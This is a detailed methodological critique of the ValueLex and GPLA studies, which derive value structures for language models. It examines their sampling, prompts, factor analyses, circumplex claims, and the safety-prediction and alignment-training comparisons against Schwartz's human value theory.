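Larger models showed a stronger preference for competence and scored slightly lower on the other values, which Biedma and colleagues describe as a possible trade-off. Such a trade-off is in tension with their claim that the models' values don't conflict. The evidence for an effect of size is also weak, because they don't know the size of 11 of the 32 models and report no statistical test of the trend.

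### 525 respondents or 32?

The human studies relied on hundreds of people, each with their own priorities. ValueLex obtained a similar number of respondents by varying two sampling settings, temperature and top-p, which control how a model picks each word from its calculated probabilities.

Suppose a model is about to name a value and gives "honesty" a probability of 50%, "accuracy" 30% and "kindness" 20%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them, which raises "honesty" to 66% and lowers "kindness" to 11%. Setting top-p to 0.7 keeps only the most likely words needed to reach a combined 70%, which removes "kindness". Both settings change how predictable the model's answers are, but neither puts "kindness" ahead of "honesty", so they don't give the model different priorities.

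A standard correction for clustered samples treats n respondents in groups of m, whose answers correlate at ρ within each group, as equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent respondents. With 525 respondents from 32 models, m is about 16. If the answers from one model correlate at 0.8 across settings (an assumed figure, since Biedma and colleagues don't report one), the 525 respondents are equivalent to about 39 independent ones, far fewer than a factor analysis of 197 words needs. Some of the 32 models are also closely related, with three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and five of Llama 2.

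Ye and colleagues make the same objection in their GPLA paper, citing earlier work that found sampling settings do not steer models towards particular values. They used steering prompts to obtain more varied subjects.

### The approved answer

Developers train assistants to be accurate, helpful and fair, and often to describe themselves that way. A model asked about its values may therefore give the description its developer wanted. Ye and colleagues point out that people also give socially acceptable answers about their values. Most people, however, have not been trained to give a particular answer.

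The wording of the prompts makes this worse. Eight of the 15 address the respondent as an LLM or a language model, and one asks for values to "prioritize in your responses". These are questions about how to do a job. When Swiss officers rated values for their everyday military decisions, their ratings produced a factor called good soldiership, so it is not very surprising that models asked about their work as language models produced one called competence. ValueLex may have found the values of a role, and different questions might have brought out others.

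Later work by an overlapping group of researchers gives another reason to distrust direct questions. In *Value Compass Benchmarks*, Yao, Yi and colleagues (2025) argue that questionnaires and multiple-choice tests measure what a model knows about values, and so overestimate how far it acts on them. They tested Llama 2 70B Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on the five moral foundations. Both models scored implausibly high when they judged moral statements or filled in questionnaires, and much lower when the researchers evaluated the models' responses to open prompts. Harder prompts may account for part of the gap, but it is large enough to cast doubt on a model's own account of its values.

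Asking a model to list value words is as direct as giving it a questionnaire, so this argument applies to the first stage of ValueLex. Yao and colleagues still kept ValueLex's dimensions as one of four value systems for comparing 33 newer models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They evaluate the models' behaviour more convincingly, but the dimensions come from the old word lists.

### Words on the same list

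Biedma and colleagues treated words that often appear in the same response as related values. In a rating study, near-synonyms correlate strongly, but in a list they tend not to appear together because writers try not to repeat themselves.

Imagine 100 responses, of which 45 contain "honesty" and 45 contain "truthfulness", but only five contain both. If we code each word as 1 when it appears and 0 when it doesn't, the correlation is

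(0.05 − 0.45 × 0.45) / (0.45 × 0.55) = −0.62.

The two words name nearly the same value, yet the calculation makes them look like opposites. Conversely, "accuracy" and "fairness" may appear together only because both are common in descriptions of a good assistant. Co-occurrence therefore reflects list-making habits as well as any link between the values.

The clustering step can repair some of this by regrouping words with similar meanings. But it uses embeddings, which reflect how people use the words in ordinary text. To the extent that clustering decided the final groups, the three dimensions sort 197 English words by meaning, and the models' priorities had little influence on them.

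### How Ye and colleagues tested it

Ye and colleagues tested the ValueLex lexicon for gaps by comparing its words with Schwartz's ten values. They counted a value as missing if every word in the lexicon had an embedding similarity to it below 0.53, a threshold they took from Sorensen and colleagues' work on Kaleido. Achievement, self-direction and hedonism were missing. The researchers gave examples of all three from models' answers to indirect questions, such as encouragement to take a challenging course (achievement) and a stated belief in "pursuing joyful projects" (hedonism).

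The gap for hedonism is believable, since pleasure is an unlikely value for a chatbot to list. For self-direction, the test may be too strict. The lexicon contains "freedom" and "creativity", and Yao and colleagues explain self-direction as freedom, independence and privacy. A word can express part of a value without resembling its name closely enough to pass the threshold. Still, direct questions seem to understate self-direction, since *Value Portrait*, a benchmark based on realistic conversations with users, found it among the values that 44 language models prioritised most.

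It is also unclear which list Ye and colleagues examined. They count 745 unique values from ValueLex, one source for their own lexicon, but the original paper reports 197, and neither paper explains the difference. The original paper's two lists, 197 words from the main analysis and 564 from pretrained models, add up to 761, so 745 would fit a combined list if 16 words appear in both. But Ye and colleagues describe their 745 as coming from fine-tuned models, which would exclude the 564. They may instead have used a longer list from before the final pruning. Their total of 5,151 value mentions does not identify the list, because it matches neither the 43,884 words from the main analysis nor the 11,652 from the pretrained models. If the 745 did include the pretrained models' words, then "independence" and "leisure" were on the list, which would further weaken the claim that self-direction and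 hedonism were missing.

They also tested the co-occurrence method. They assigned each ValueLex word to the most similar of Schwartz's ten values and calculated how often words for different values appeared together. Power and achievement went together, as his theory predicts, but most of the pattern contradicted his circle of values. On their rescaled measure, benevolence scored 0.71 with achievement, which should be far from it on the circle, and −0.10 with its neighbour universalism. Hedonism and stimulation, also neighbours, had the lowest score, −0.73.

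Ye and colleagues had just found that three of the ten values in this comparison were missing: achievement, self-direction and hedonism. Every word had to be assigned to a value, so the figures for these three come from words that had failed the researchers' own similarity test. Hedonism and stimulation also had negative scores with all the other values, but this may only mean that few words belonged to them and that they rarely appeared with other values.

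The larger problem is that this test treats the human circle as the correct answer. Biedma and colleagues wanted to learn whether language models have a different value structure, but a method that correctly found one would fail the test. Ye and colleagues themselves write that Schwartz's system may not capture the psychology of language models. It would be fairer to divide the models into two halves and check whether both give the same groups of words, as the Spanish researchers did with their students.

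## How does GPLA build a value system for language models, and what did it find?

GPLA replaces the two weakest parts of ValueLex, the direct questions and the counting of words that appear together. Ye and colleagues collect value words mainly from text that models wrote in answer to other questions, then score every model on every word, much as people in a human study rate every word on the list. Language models carry out these steps. A parser splits the text into perceptions, Kaleido identifies the values behind them, and ValueLlama scores how far they support a given value.

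If C is the collection of text and M the set of subjects, the method has five steps:

1. P = parse(C). The parser extracts the perceptions P from the text.
2. V, f = name(P). Kaleido proposes values for each perception, which gives a list of candidates V and a count f of how often each came up.
3. V* = filter(V, f). A filter removes near-duplicates and keeps the more frequent word of each pair.
4. X = measure(V*, M). GPV scores every subject on every remaining value. The result is a table X with one row per subject and one column per value.
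5. F, Λ = PCA(X). Principal components analysis turns the correlations between the columns into factors F and loadings Λ.

Ye and colleagues illustrate the first two steps with a schoolchild's account of a day in which the child found some money and handed it to a police officer. The parser turns this into the perception "Acting generously by giving found money to a police officer", and the values identified for it are honesty and altruism. The child didn't mention generosity, so the parser's output already contains an interpretation before anything is scored.

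### From 127,407 mentions to 123 values

The text came from four sources, one of which is a safety dataset called BeaverTails.

| Source | Perceptions | Value mentions | Different values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueBench (answers to requests for advice) | 11,928 | 37,526 | 330 |
| GPV (models' answers from the earlier study) | 24,179 | 62,762 | 361 |
| BeaverTails (3,012 responses) | 10,008 | 21,968 | 395 |
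| ValueLex (words that models listed) | – | 5,151 | 745 |
| All four | | 127,407 | 1,183 |
| After filtering | | | 123 |

ValueLex supplied 4% of the mentions but 63% of the distinct values, and the other three sources together added only 438 more. Most candidate values therefore came from the direct questions that Ye and colleagues criticise. "Unbiased" and "accessibility", both typical ValueLex words, remain on the final list.

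The filter compares candidates by how much their wording overlaps and how similar their embeddings are. In the diagram of the method, "well-being" (14,701 mentions) replaces "health" (826). The filter removed nine out of ten candidates but still left some words that mean nearly the same thing, such as "equity" and "equality", "punctuality" and "timeliness", or "legality", "law-abiding behaviour" and "rule-following".

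Ye and colleagues keep the more frequent word in each pair because they take frequency as a sign of priority. That would be reasonable if the text were a fair sample of what models write, but how often a value comes up also depends on what people asked. ValueBench takes its items from psychological questionnaires, and BeaverTails was compiled for research on harmful content. A different mix of questions would have changed the counts and, in some pairs, which word was kept.

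To test whether the list leaves anything out, the researchers drew 512 real conversations between people and chatbots from a public collection. They found an average of 47.6 of the 123 values in each conversation, and never fewer than six. This shows that the list applies widely, but not that it is complete, because the scorer checks only for listed values. The researchers also chose four types of conversation in which they expected values to come up, and the high average suggests that the scorer uses a loose standard of relevance.

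### 33 models in 21 roles

The researchers used 33 instruction-tuned models. Five are from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini), five are versions of Meta's Llama, and seven are Alibaba's Qwen1.5 in different sizes. The rest are versions of Gemma, Mistral, Baichuan 2, InternLM, SOLAR, Yi, Tulu 2 and Vicuna. The newest, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, date from 2024. Most are small (25 have 14 billion parameters or fewer). Several are closely related, since Tulu 2 and Vicuna are further-trained versions of Llama 2.

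Each model answered under 21 prompts, which gives 33 × 21 = 693 subjects. One prompt is neutral ("You are a helpful assistant"). The other 20 instruct the model to answer as an assistant that desires a particular thing. Nineteen of these correspond to the nineteen values in Schwartz's refined theory, such as hedonism, for which the assistant desires "taking advantage of every opportunity to enjoy life's pleasures". The last is about concern for animal welfare. The labels of the two power prompts appear to be swapped in Ye and colleagues' list, where "dominance" is paired with money and "resources" with authority over others. This doesn't affect the results, because the analysis pools all the prompts.

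A language model then wrote one question for each of the 123 values. Its instructions were to pose as a human user asking for advice and to use dilemmas, because direct questions tend to produce generic or flattering answers. One example in the instructions is whether to choose a career you love or one that pays well. All 693 subjects answered every question, giving 85,239 answers, and GPV used all of each subject's answers to score it on every value.

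These questions are less leading than those in ValueLex, which asked models about their work and elicited the values of an assistant. But GPLA asks models for advice about life, so their answers partly reflect the values of an adviser. For example, a model that advises a user to leave the office on time supports work-life balance for the user, but it may not treat work-life balance as important in its own conduct.

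### What the steering prompts do to the correlations

Without steering, the models might differ too little to analyse. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 newer models as agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with tools, and found that their priorities were very similar. On one list of everyday values, privacy ranked in the bottom two for all 14. Factors can only come from differences between subjects, so a study of models with similar priorities needs a way to create differences. Steering prompts do this much better than ValueLex's sampling settings.

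Ye and colleagues argue that prompts based on Schwartz's values don't bias the structure of the value system. In their view, steering a model towards power increases the model's emphasis on power but doesn't change how power relates to self-direction. They add that companies often give models roles in practice, and that psychologists often build on existing theories.

The argument about bias is wrong as a general statement, because the choice of subjects affects correlations. Suppose that among models with the same prompt, adventure and safety are unrelated, and that each score has a standard deviation of 0.1 and so a variance of 0.01. A third of the subjects now get a neutral prompt. Another third get a prompt that raises adventure by 0.3 and lowers safety by 0.3, and the remaining third get one that does the reverse. The prompts add 0.06 to the variance of each value and −0.06 to their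 covariance, so the correlation across all subjects is

−0.06 / (0.01 + 0.06) = −0.86.

The two values now look like near-perfect opposites, although they are unrelated among models with the same prompt.

The researchers' position has some merit, though. A steering prompt that asks for excitement doesn't mention safety, so if models then put less weight on safety, they must link the two values in some way, which is worth knowing. But they may have learned that link from stories about adventurous people. The structure would then describe how models play characters, not how priorities go together in unsteered models. Subtracting each prompt's average scores before computing the correlations would show how much of the structure remains, but the researchers do not report doing this.

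The 693 subjects are also far from independent, so treating them as separate respondents overstates the evidence. If each score were the sum of a model effect and a prompt effect, the whole table could be rebuilt from 33 model profiles and 21 prompt profiles. Real scores will contain more than that, since models respond to the same prompt in different ways.

### Accuracy, from an answer to a loading

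Following one value through the method shows what a loading contains. The answers and scores below are invented, except for the final loading.

For example, if a model in one of the original collections advises someone to check the figures in an article before sharing it, the parser extracts the perception "Checking figures before sharing them". Kaleido then identifies accuracy and honesty, and each gets one more mention. If "precision" is also on the list and similar enough to accuracy, the filter keeps the one with more mentions, in this case accuracy.

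A language model next writes a question about it, perhaps whether to hand in a report tonight with unchecked figures or ask for more time. Under the neutral prompt, Llama 3 8B might recommend asking for more time, and two perceptions from that answer might score 0.9 and 0.8 for accuracy. In another answer, it might write that a little exaggeration makes a party story more fun, which might score −0.4. Llama's accuracy score would then be (0.9 + 0.8 − 0.4)/3 = 0.43. The actual score averages the relevant perceptions from all 123 answers.

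The same model gets another score for the value "accuracy" when a prompt tells it to desire an exciting life, and another under each of the remaining prompts. With the other 32 models included, accuracy has 693 scores. The researchers correlate these with the scores for the other 122 values, and principal components analysis condenses all 7,503 correlations between values into a few factors. Accuracy has a loading of 0.485 on the factor called Social Responsibility.

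This factor accounts for about a quarter of the variation in accuracy (the squared loading is 0.24), compared with 79% for equity, which has a loading of 0.890. Accuracy is therefore a weak member of the group, and readers might have expected it under Rationality with logic and objectivity. Perhaps models mostly bring up accuracy when a mistake could hurt someone. Ye and colleagues publish only one loading per value, so readers can't tell how close accuracy came to being grouped under Rationality.

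### Five factors of very different sizes

The scree plot flattens at the fifth or sixth factor. Ye and colleagues kept five because those five were reliable. The last column below gives the average correlation between a factor's words, calculated from its Cronbach's alpha by assuming the words vary about equally.

| Factor | Words | Highest loadings | Alpha | Implied average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
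| Social Responsibility | 43 | Equity 0.890; empathy 0.885; teamwork 0.872 | 0.957 | 0.34 |
| Risk-Taking | 24 | Challenge 0.812; boldness 0.804; adventure 0.798 | 0.919 | 0.32 |
| Rule-Following | 15 | Realism 0.708; order 0.694; responsibility 0.682 | 0.842 | 0.26 |
| Self-Competence | 6 | Confidence 0.601; impact 0.527; proactivity 0.460 | 0.761 | 0.35 |
| Rationality | 4 | Objectivity 0.705; evidence-based 0.649; logic 0.618 | 0.722 | 0.39 |

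The alphas fall steadily from the first factor to the last, but the implied correlations between words don't. Social Responsibility has a very high alpha mainly because it has 43 words. Rationality has the lowest alpha because it has only four, although these seem to correlate with each other at least as strongly.

The five factors contain 92 words, so 31 of the 123 are missing. Ye and colleagues say they removed some values to get clear loadings and reliable factors, as Aavik and Allik had done with Estonian words. This is common practice, but it makes the alphas higher than they would be in new data, because they chose the words partly for their effect on reliability. They do not list the words they removed. If several of those belonged together, they might have formed a sixth factor.

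The confidence intervals have problems too. In the preprint, Ye and colleagues give the interval for the alpha of Self-Competence as 0.732 to 0.787 in one table and 0.346 to 0.481 in another. The second must be a mistake, since it doesn't contain the alpha, and the published version has 0.732 to 0.787 in both places. All five published intervals match the standard formula for 693 independent subjects. If the data were equivalent to only 33 independent subjects, the interval for Rationality would run from about 0.53 to 0.85 instead of from 0.686 to 0.754. The correct width is probably somewhere between these two, so it is uncertain whether Rationality reaches the usual minimum of 0.7.

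The size of a factor is weak evidence of its importance to models, because it depends on how strictly the filter removed similar words and on which words the researchers dropped afterwards.

Social Responsibility is also broader than its name suggests. Along with equity and democracy, it contains knowledge, personal growth, professionalism, hope and work-life balance. None of its 43 words has a negative loading. It looks partly like the general factor in the human studies, and Ye and colleagues do not mention centring the scores to remove such a factor.

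Risk-Taking has a more specific meaning because values load on it in both directions. Change, flexibility and creativity load positively, while stability (−0.701), conformity (−0.671), safety (−0.653), comfort and tradition load negatively. This is close to Schwartz's opposition between openness to change and conservation. Many of the steering prompts create the same contrast, since some steer toward excitement or independence and others toward safety, tradition or obedience.

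Rationality is the most interesting factor here because none of the 21 prompts directly steers the models toward logic, evidence or objectivity. It may still reflect ValueLlama's tendency to give similar scores to words with similar meanings. The factor also contains only four words, so it needs confirmation from other models and another scorer before anyone treats it as a basic value of language models.

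### A circle with one clear opposition

Ye and colleagues report that their factors form a circle of compatible and opposing values. The evidence consists of ten correlations:

| | Risk-Taking | Rule-Following | Self-Competence | Rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Responsibility | −0.10 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Risk-Taking | | −0.55 | 0.28 | −0.15 |
| Rule-Following | | | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Self-Competence | | | | 0.02 |

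Social Responsibility, Rule-Following and Rationality correlate positively with one another. Risk-Taking correlates negatively with all three, but only its correlation with Rule-Following is substantial. It shares 1% of its variance with Social Responsibility and 2% with Rationality, so it is more accurately described as the opposite of Rule-Following and nearly unrelated to the other two.

Even the one clear opposition, between Risk-Taking and Rule-Following, partly reflects what the words mean. Safety and stability lower the Risk-Taking score, while prudence and order raise the Rule-Following score, so an answer that recommends caution will tend to do both.

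The researchers placed the factors on a circle using a statistical model by Michael Browne, in which correlations fall as the distance around the circle grows. They conclude that the results "verify the presence of a circumplex structure", meaning a circular one. This is hard to verify with five factors, which have only ten correlations between them. Without added restrictions, Browne's model has at least ten free parameters: four angles, five numbers for how well each factor fits the circle, and at least one for how quickly the correlations fall. With that many parameters, the model's fit can't test whether the structure is circular. The researchers do not mention any restrictions or report how well the model fits.

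The correlations would fit a line about as well as a circle. If the factors are ordered as Risk-Taking, Self-Competence, Social Responsibility, Rationality and Rule-Following, those near each other mostly have higher correlations than those far apart. A full circle would also need opposites for the three middle factors, which have none. For example, Social Responsibility's lowest correlation with any other factor is −0.10.

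It's also unclear where these correlations come from, since ordinary principal components are uncorrelated with one another, as are varimax factors. The researchers may have used an oblique rotation or averaged the words in each factor, but they don't describe doing either.

### Do the scores hold up with other questions?

To check consistency, Ye and colleagues measured 17 of the models twice under the neutral prompt, once with questions from the GPV study and once with prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, taken from the safety benchmark SALAD-Bench. They then correlated each model's value scores from the two sets. The average correlation was 0.87.

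Fourteen of the 17 models reached at least 0.88. The others were Qwen1.5 1.8B at 0.759, Vicuna 7B at 0.716 and the first version of Mistral 7B Instruct at 0.186. The second version of Mistral 7B Instruct reached 0.980, so a low figure is not typical of the whole model family. Without the first version, the average across models is 0.92.

This is encouraging for GPV as a measuring tool because the two sets of questions are very different, but it is weaker evidence for the five factors. A correlation within one model compares its priorities on two occasions, so it tests the value hierarchy, although Ye and colleagues present it as consistency of the value structure. To test the structure, they would have to recompute the loadings from the second set of answers and compare the two sets using congruence coefficients.

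The figure of 0.87 also lacks a baseline. If the correlations cover only the five factor scores, as the paper's description suggests, a high value is easy to reach. Most assistants probably score high on Social Responsibility and low on Risk-Taking, so scores from two different models might correlate almost as strongly as two sets of scores from the same model.

Ye and colleagues also found that models with more consistent values tended to score higher on the benchmark's measure of safety, with a correlation of 0.73. This correlation depends entirely on the three least consistent models, which also have the three lowest safety scores. Among the other 14 models, it is about zero (−0.03).

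### Work since GPLA

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of GPLA on models from 2025 or 2026, or a version in another language. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they worked only in English and that models' values can vary between languages. A rerun should be fairly easy, because software does almost all the work and they publish the question-writing instructions and the steering prompts.

*Agent-ValueBench*, which tests 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, shares three authors with GPLA. Dong and colleagues took 28 value systems with 332 dimensions from psychological inventories instead of using GPLA to derive a new structure. They then wrote 4,335 tasks in which two values conflict. For example, an agent might have to choose between them while it handles files or bookings. A language model judges the agent's actions.

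Dong and colleagues compared four models and found that the same model showed very different value tendencies when it answered multiple-choice questions and when it acted as an agent on matching items. The test format also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of acting as an agent. Still, GPLA's five factors come only from advice given in conversation, and nobody has checked whether they also appear in what agents do.

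Other studies have used human frameworks or applied factor methods for a different purpose. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) organises its data by Schwartz's ten values. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) applies principal components analysis and varimax rotation to Q-sorts, in which respondents sort statements on a scale, here from −4 to 4. It correlates respondents with each other, whereas GPLA correlates values. Its three human factors are therefore shared outlooks, each with its own ranking of the statements, and cannot be used to confirm or refute GPLA's five groups of value words.

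## Do the tests show that GPLA's structure fits language models better?

Ye and colleagues compared their five factors with Schwartz's values in three tests. GPLA did better on every measure in the table below except the RMSEA.

| Measure | Better if | GPLA, five factors | Schwartz, four higher-order values | Schwartz, ten values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit: CFI | Higher | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Fit: GFI | Higher | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
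| Fit: RMSEA | Lower | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Safety prediction | Higher | 87 ± 9% | 81 ± 15% | 74 ± 16% |
| Training: harmlessness | Higher | −1.26 | – | −1.40 |
| Training: helpfulness | Higher | 2.16 | – | 2.13 |

These differences are weak evidence that GPLA describes language models better, and the reasons vary from test to test.

### How well the factors reproduce the correlations

The fit measures come from confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher decides in advance which word belongs to which factor, then checks how closely the correlations implied by that arrangement match the observed ones. Two words on the same factor should correlate at the product of their loadings. For words on different factors, that product is also multiplied by the correlation between the factors. In GPLA's published figures, for example, equity and empathy load on Social Responsibility at 0.890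 and 0.885, so they should correlate at 0.79. Objectivity loads on Rationality at 0.705, and the two factors correlate at 0.40, so equity and objectivity should correlate at 0.890 × 0.40 × 0.705 = 0.25.

The GFI is roughly the share of the observed variances and covariances that the model reproduces. The other two indices start from χ², which measures the total mismatch. They compare it with the degrees of freedom (df), the number of observed variances and covariances minus the number of parameters the model can adjust. With n subjects,

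RMSEA = √((χ² − df) / (df · (n − 1)))

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀),

where the subscript 0 marks a baseline model in which no two words correlate. The RMSEA therefore measures misfit per degree of freedom, and the CFI measures how much of the baseline's misfit the model removes.

Psychologists usually want a CFI and GFI of at least 0.90, and many ask for a CFI of 0.95. They accept an RMSEA up to about 0.08 and call anything above 0.10 poor. All three models fail by these standards. The cut-offs are somewhat strict here, because the CFI tends to fall when a model covers many words, but a CFI of 0.68 is still far from acceptable. Ye and colleagues conclude from the comparison that their system fits the data better. Even if it does, a model with five factors and each word assigned to only one describes the correlations among these values poorly.

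The CFI and RMSEA also disagree about which model is best. Because df and df₀ are almost equal for models of this size, the two formulas combine into

CFI ≈ 1 − (RMSEA / RMSEA₀)².

Solving for the baseline gives an RMSEA₀ of about 0.21 for GPLA, 0.15 for Schwartz's four values and 0.12 for his ten. The baseline fits worst for GPLA because its words correlate most strongly with one another, which leaves more misfit for the factors to remove. If GPLA had the four-value model's baseline, its RMSEA of 0.12 would give a CFI of only about 0.36. Its higher CFI therefore depends on its more strongly correlated words. Comparing the models by RMSEA is also biased, since RMSEA tends to make models of strongly correlated words look worse.

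### An uneven contest

A baseline depends only on the words and the subjects, so different baselines mean that the models were not fitted to the same data. The study also reports the AIC and BIC, which help to identify the words each model covered. Both indices penalise a model for each parameter, and the BIC minus the AIC equals k(ln n − 2) for k parameters and n subjects. With 693 subjects, the published differences give 252 parameters for Schwartz's four values and 194 for GPLA. These are exactly the numbers needed to fit 123 words with four correlated factors and 92 words with five.

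It seems that the four-value model had to account for the whole lexicon, while GPLA's model covered only the words that Ye and colleagues had kept for their clear loadings. GPLA's lower AIC and BIC are weak evidence that its system is better, because these indices can only rank models of the same data.

The comparison also put Schwartz's values at a disadvantage. Ye and colleagues derived GPLA's factors from half of the measurements and tested them on the other half. For Schwartz's values, an embedding model assigned each word to the value with the most similar meaning. It had to assign every word, including words such as "logic" and "punctuality" that may not fit his theory.

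The results suggest that this sorting went badly. If it had followed the hierarchy that groups Schwartz's ten basic values under four higher-order ones, a model with ten freely correlated factors should have fitted about as well as the four-factor model, or better. Instead, the CFI fell from 0.56 with four factors to 0.23 with ten. The comparison therefore largely tests how an embedding model sorts words into Schwartz's categories.

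Holding back half of the data was sensible, but Ye and colleagues don't say that they kept whole models or prompts apart. If they split the 693 subjects at random, nearly every model and prompt appeared in both halves. They also bootstrapped the data, drawing subjects at random with repeats, to get at least five data points per word. Repeated rows make the sample larger without adding information. Keeping all the versions of Llama or Qwen out of the first half would have been a harder test of whether the factors hold for new models.

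The two systems have similar reliability. GPLA's factors have Cronbach's alphas from 0.72 to 0.96. In *Value Portrait*, a benchmark based on realistic conversations, the scales for Schwartz's values have alphas from 0.76 to 0.96 on language models' responses, according to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values. The two sets of scales use different items, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but scales for human values can clearly give consistent scores for language models too.

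### Predicting which model is safer

In the second test, Ye and colleagues used the value scores to predict which of two models had the higher score on SALAD-Bench, the safety benchmark. They used a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons between pairs into scores. It multiplies each of a model's value scores by a weight and adds the results to get a safety score s. The probability that model i is safer than model j is then

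P(i safer than j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ)).

If two models score 1.2 and 0.4, for example, the first has a predicted 69% chance of being safer. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions match the known order of the training models as closely as possible.

Ye and colleagues reused the set-up from their earlier GPV study, which had safety scores for 17 models. They trained on nine models, used four to decide when to stop training, and tested on the other four, repeating this with 30 random splits. Four test models make six pairs, so GPLA, at 87%, ordered about 5.2 of the six correctly on average, compared with 4.9 for Schwartz's four values and 4.4 for his ten.

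The spreads of 9, 15 and 16 points overlap widely. They appear to describe how much accuracy varied between splits, so the averages are more precise than the spreads suggest. The six-point gap between GPLA and Schwartz's four values would be a little under two standard errors if the 30 splits were independent, but every split reuses the same 17 models, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Schwartz's ten values contain more detail than the four, yet they predicted less well, probably because the training set was so small. With ten weights and nine training models, the classifier can usually put the training models in any order, including the right one, without learning anything that applies to other models. This is harder with four or five weights. Similarly, in the GPV study, adding Schwartz's values to another framework lowered that framework's accuracy from 86% to 76%. GPLA's advantage over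 the ten values may therefore come partly from having half as many dimensions.

The framework that reached 86% was a human one, Geert Hofstede's, which social scientists use to compare national cultures on six dimensions, such as individualism, power distance (acceptance of unequal power) and long-term orientation. Schwartz's ten values reached 73% in the same study, close to their 74% in the GPLA study. Ye and colleagues had cited Hofstede's result as a reason to doubt that Schwartz's values were the best choice, but they left Hofstede's framework out of the GPLA comparison.

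Hofstede's 86% is probably slightly too high, since it was the best of 15 combinations of frameworks, and its spread of 14 points is wider than GPLA's. Still, Hofstede's dimensions, which were made for comparing countries, came within one point of GPLA, which was made for language models. This is the strongest reason to doubt that building GPLA from AI text made it better at predicting safety.

The weights have a plausible pattern. Social Responsibility (0.81), Rule-Following (0.78) and Rationality (0.77) raise the predicted safety, while Risk-Taking (−0.74) and Self-Competence (−0.89) lower it. The weights don't show that making a model more rational would make it safer, since the factors are correlated and GPV scored the values from answers to the benchmark's own prompts.

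### Training a model towards a set of values

For the third test, Ye and colleagues adapted BaseAlign, an existing method that trains a language model until its answers express a chosen set of values. They first worked out a target for each value from about 16,000 pairs of answers in which people had preferred one answer to the other. If w and l are the value scores of the preferred and rejected answers, the target is the x that makes

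Σ (|x − w| − |x − l|)

as small as possible. It is meant to be close to the preferred answers and far from the rejected ones. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for answers whose value scores are close to the targets.

This formula tends to choose extreme targets. Suppose two preferred answers score 0.8 and 0.6 for some value, and the two rejected ones score 0.1 and −0.2. The sum is −1.1 at x = 0.6 and −1.5 at x = 0.8, and stays at −1.5 for any higher x. The target is therefore the highest score in the data, although the preferred answers average 0.7. With thousands of pairs, some answer will score close to 1. All five GPLA targets are at the ends of the scale (−1 for Risk-Taking and 1 for the rest), so they show which direction people preferred but almost nothing about how far to go in that direction.

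The targets for Schwartz's values are harder to defend. Eight of the ten are within 0.1 of the ones BaseAlign's developers had set by hand, and Ye and colleagues describe the two sets as a close match, but the target for hedonism moved from 0 to 1 and the one for achievement from 1 to 0. A target of 0 trains the model to be neutral on a value, since it loses reward for supporting the value as well as for opposing it. Five of Schwartz's ten values had targets between −0.1 and 0.1, so much of the training pushed the model towards neutrality on values such as self-direction, whereas GPLA's factors gave a clear direction on every dimension.

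GPLA scored 0.14 higher than Schwartz's values on harmlessness and 0.03 higher on helpfulness. Ye and colleagues report one figure for each condition, with no spread across repeated runs, so we can't tell whether such small gaps would recur. In the original BaseAlign result, Schwartz's values scored −1.52 on harmlessness. Changing the scorer, the targets and some training details raised this to −1.40 with the same ten values, a gain of 0.12, so these technical choices mattered about as much as the choice of value system.

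Self-Competence also has opposite roles in the two tests. It has the most negative weight in the safety prediction, but a target of 1 in the training. These results may still be consistent, because people may prefer answers that encourage achievement for reasons unrelated to safety. But the difference means a developer can't tell from GPLA whether more Self-Competence is desirable.

### A longer list covers more

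Ye and colleagues also argue that their lexicon more fully covers what models write about. Their 123 values covered all 512 sample conversations, while Schwartz's ten covered 93%. The scorer found none of Schwartz's ten in the remaining 36 or so conversations.

A list of 123 labels will nearly always match more text than a list of ten, whatever the labels are. A fairer comparison would have used the 56 specific values in Schwartz's original survey. Ye and colleagues could instead have checked how many conversations the names of their five factors cover. The lexicon has the better coverage, and the five factors leave out a quarter of its words.

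*Lessons Without Borders* (2026) suggests that Schwartz's ten values suit some AI text better than human text. The study compared morals that people and GPT-4o drew from stories, using language models to label each moral with any of the ten values it expressed. With GPT-4o as the labeller, 35.9% of the human morals and 2.6% of GPT-4o's matched none of the values. With Gemini, the figures were 4.8% and 0.1%. The labellers differed too much for the exact percentages to be reliable, but with both, a smaller share of GPT-4o's morals went unmatched. Story morals are a narrow kind of writing, though, and may tend to express conventional values.

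### What is new in the five factors?

Ye and colleagues measured Schwartz's ten values in the same 693 subjects and correlated them with the five factors. These correlations are the most direct evidence of whether GPLA's factors capture something that Schwartz's theory lacks.

| Schwartz's value | Social Responsibility | Risk-Taking | Rule-Following | Self-Competence | Rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
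| Self-direction | 0.05 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Stimulation | 0.04 | 0.58 | −0.20 | 0.31 | −0.10 |
| Hedonism | −0.30 | 0.49 | −0.32 | 0.05 | −0.27 |
| Achievement | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.20 | **0.66** | 0.06 |
| Power | −0.35 | 0.16 | −0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Security | 0.32 | **−0.78** | **0.62** | −0.06 | 0.21 |
| Conformity | −0.12 | −0.72 | 0.42 | −0.13 | 0.17 |
| Tradition | 0.19 | −0.57 | 0.36 | −0.06 | −0.11 |
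| Benevolence | **0.65** | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Universalism | 0.41 | 0.18 | −0.15 | 0.11 | **0.47** |

The correlations confirm that Risk-Taking is close to Schwartz's opposition between openness to change and conservation. It shares 61% of its variance with security alone. Rule-Following tends towards the conservation end of the same opposition, so two of the five factors overlap with a single dimension in Schwartz's model. Social Responsibility combines his two self-transcendence values, benevolence and universalism.

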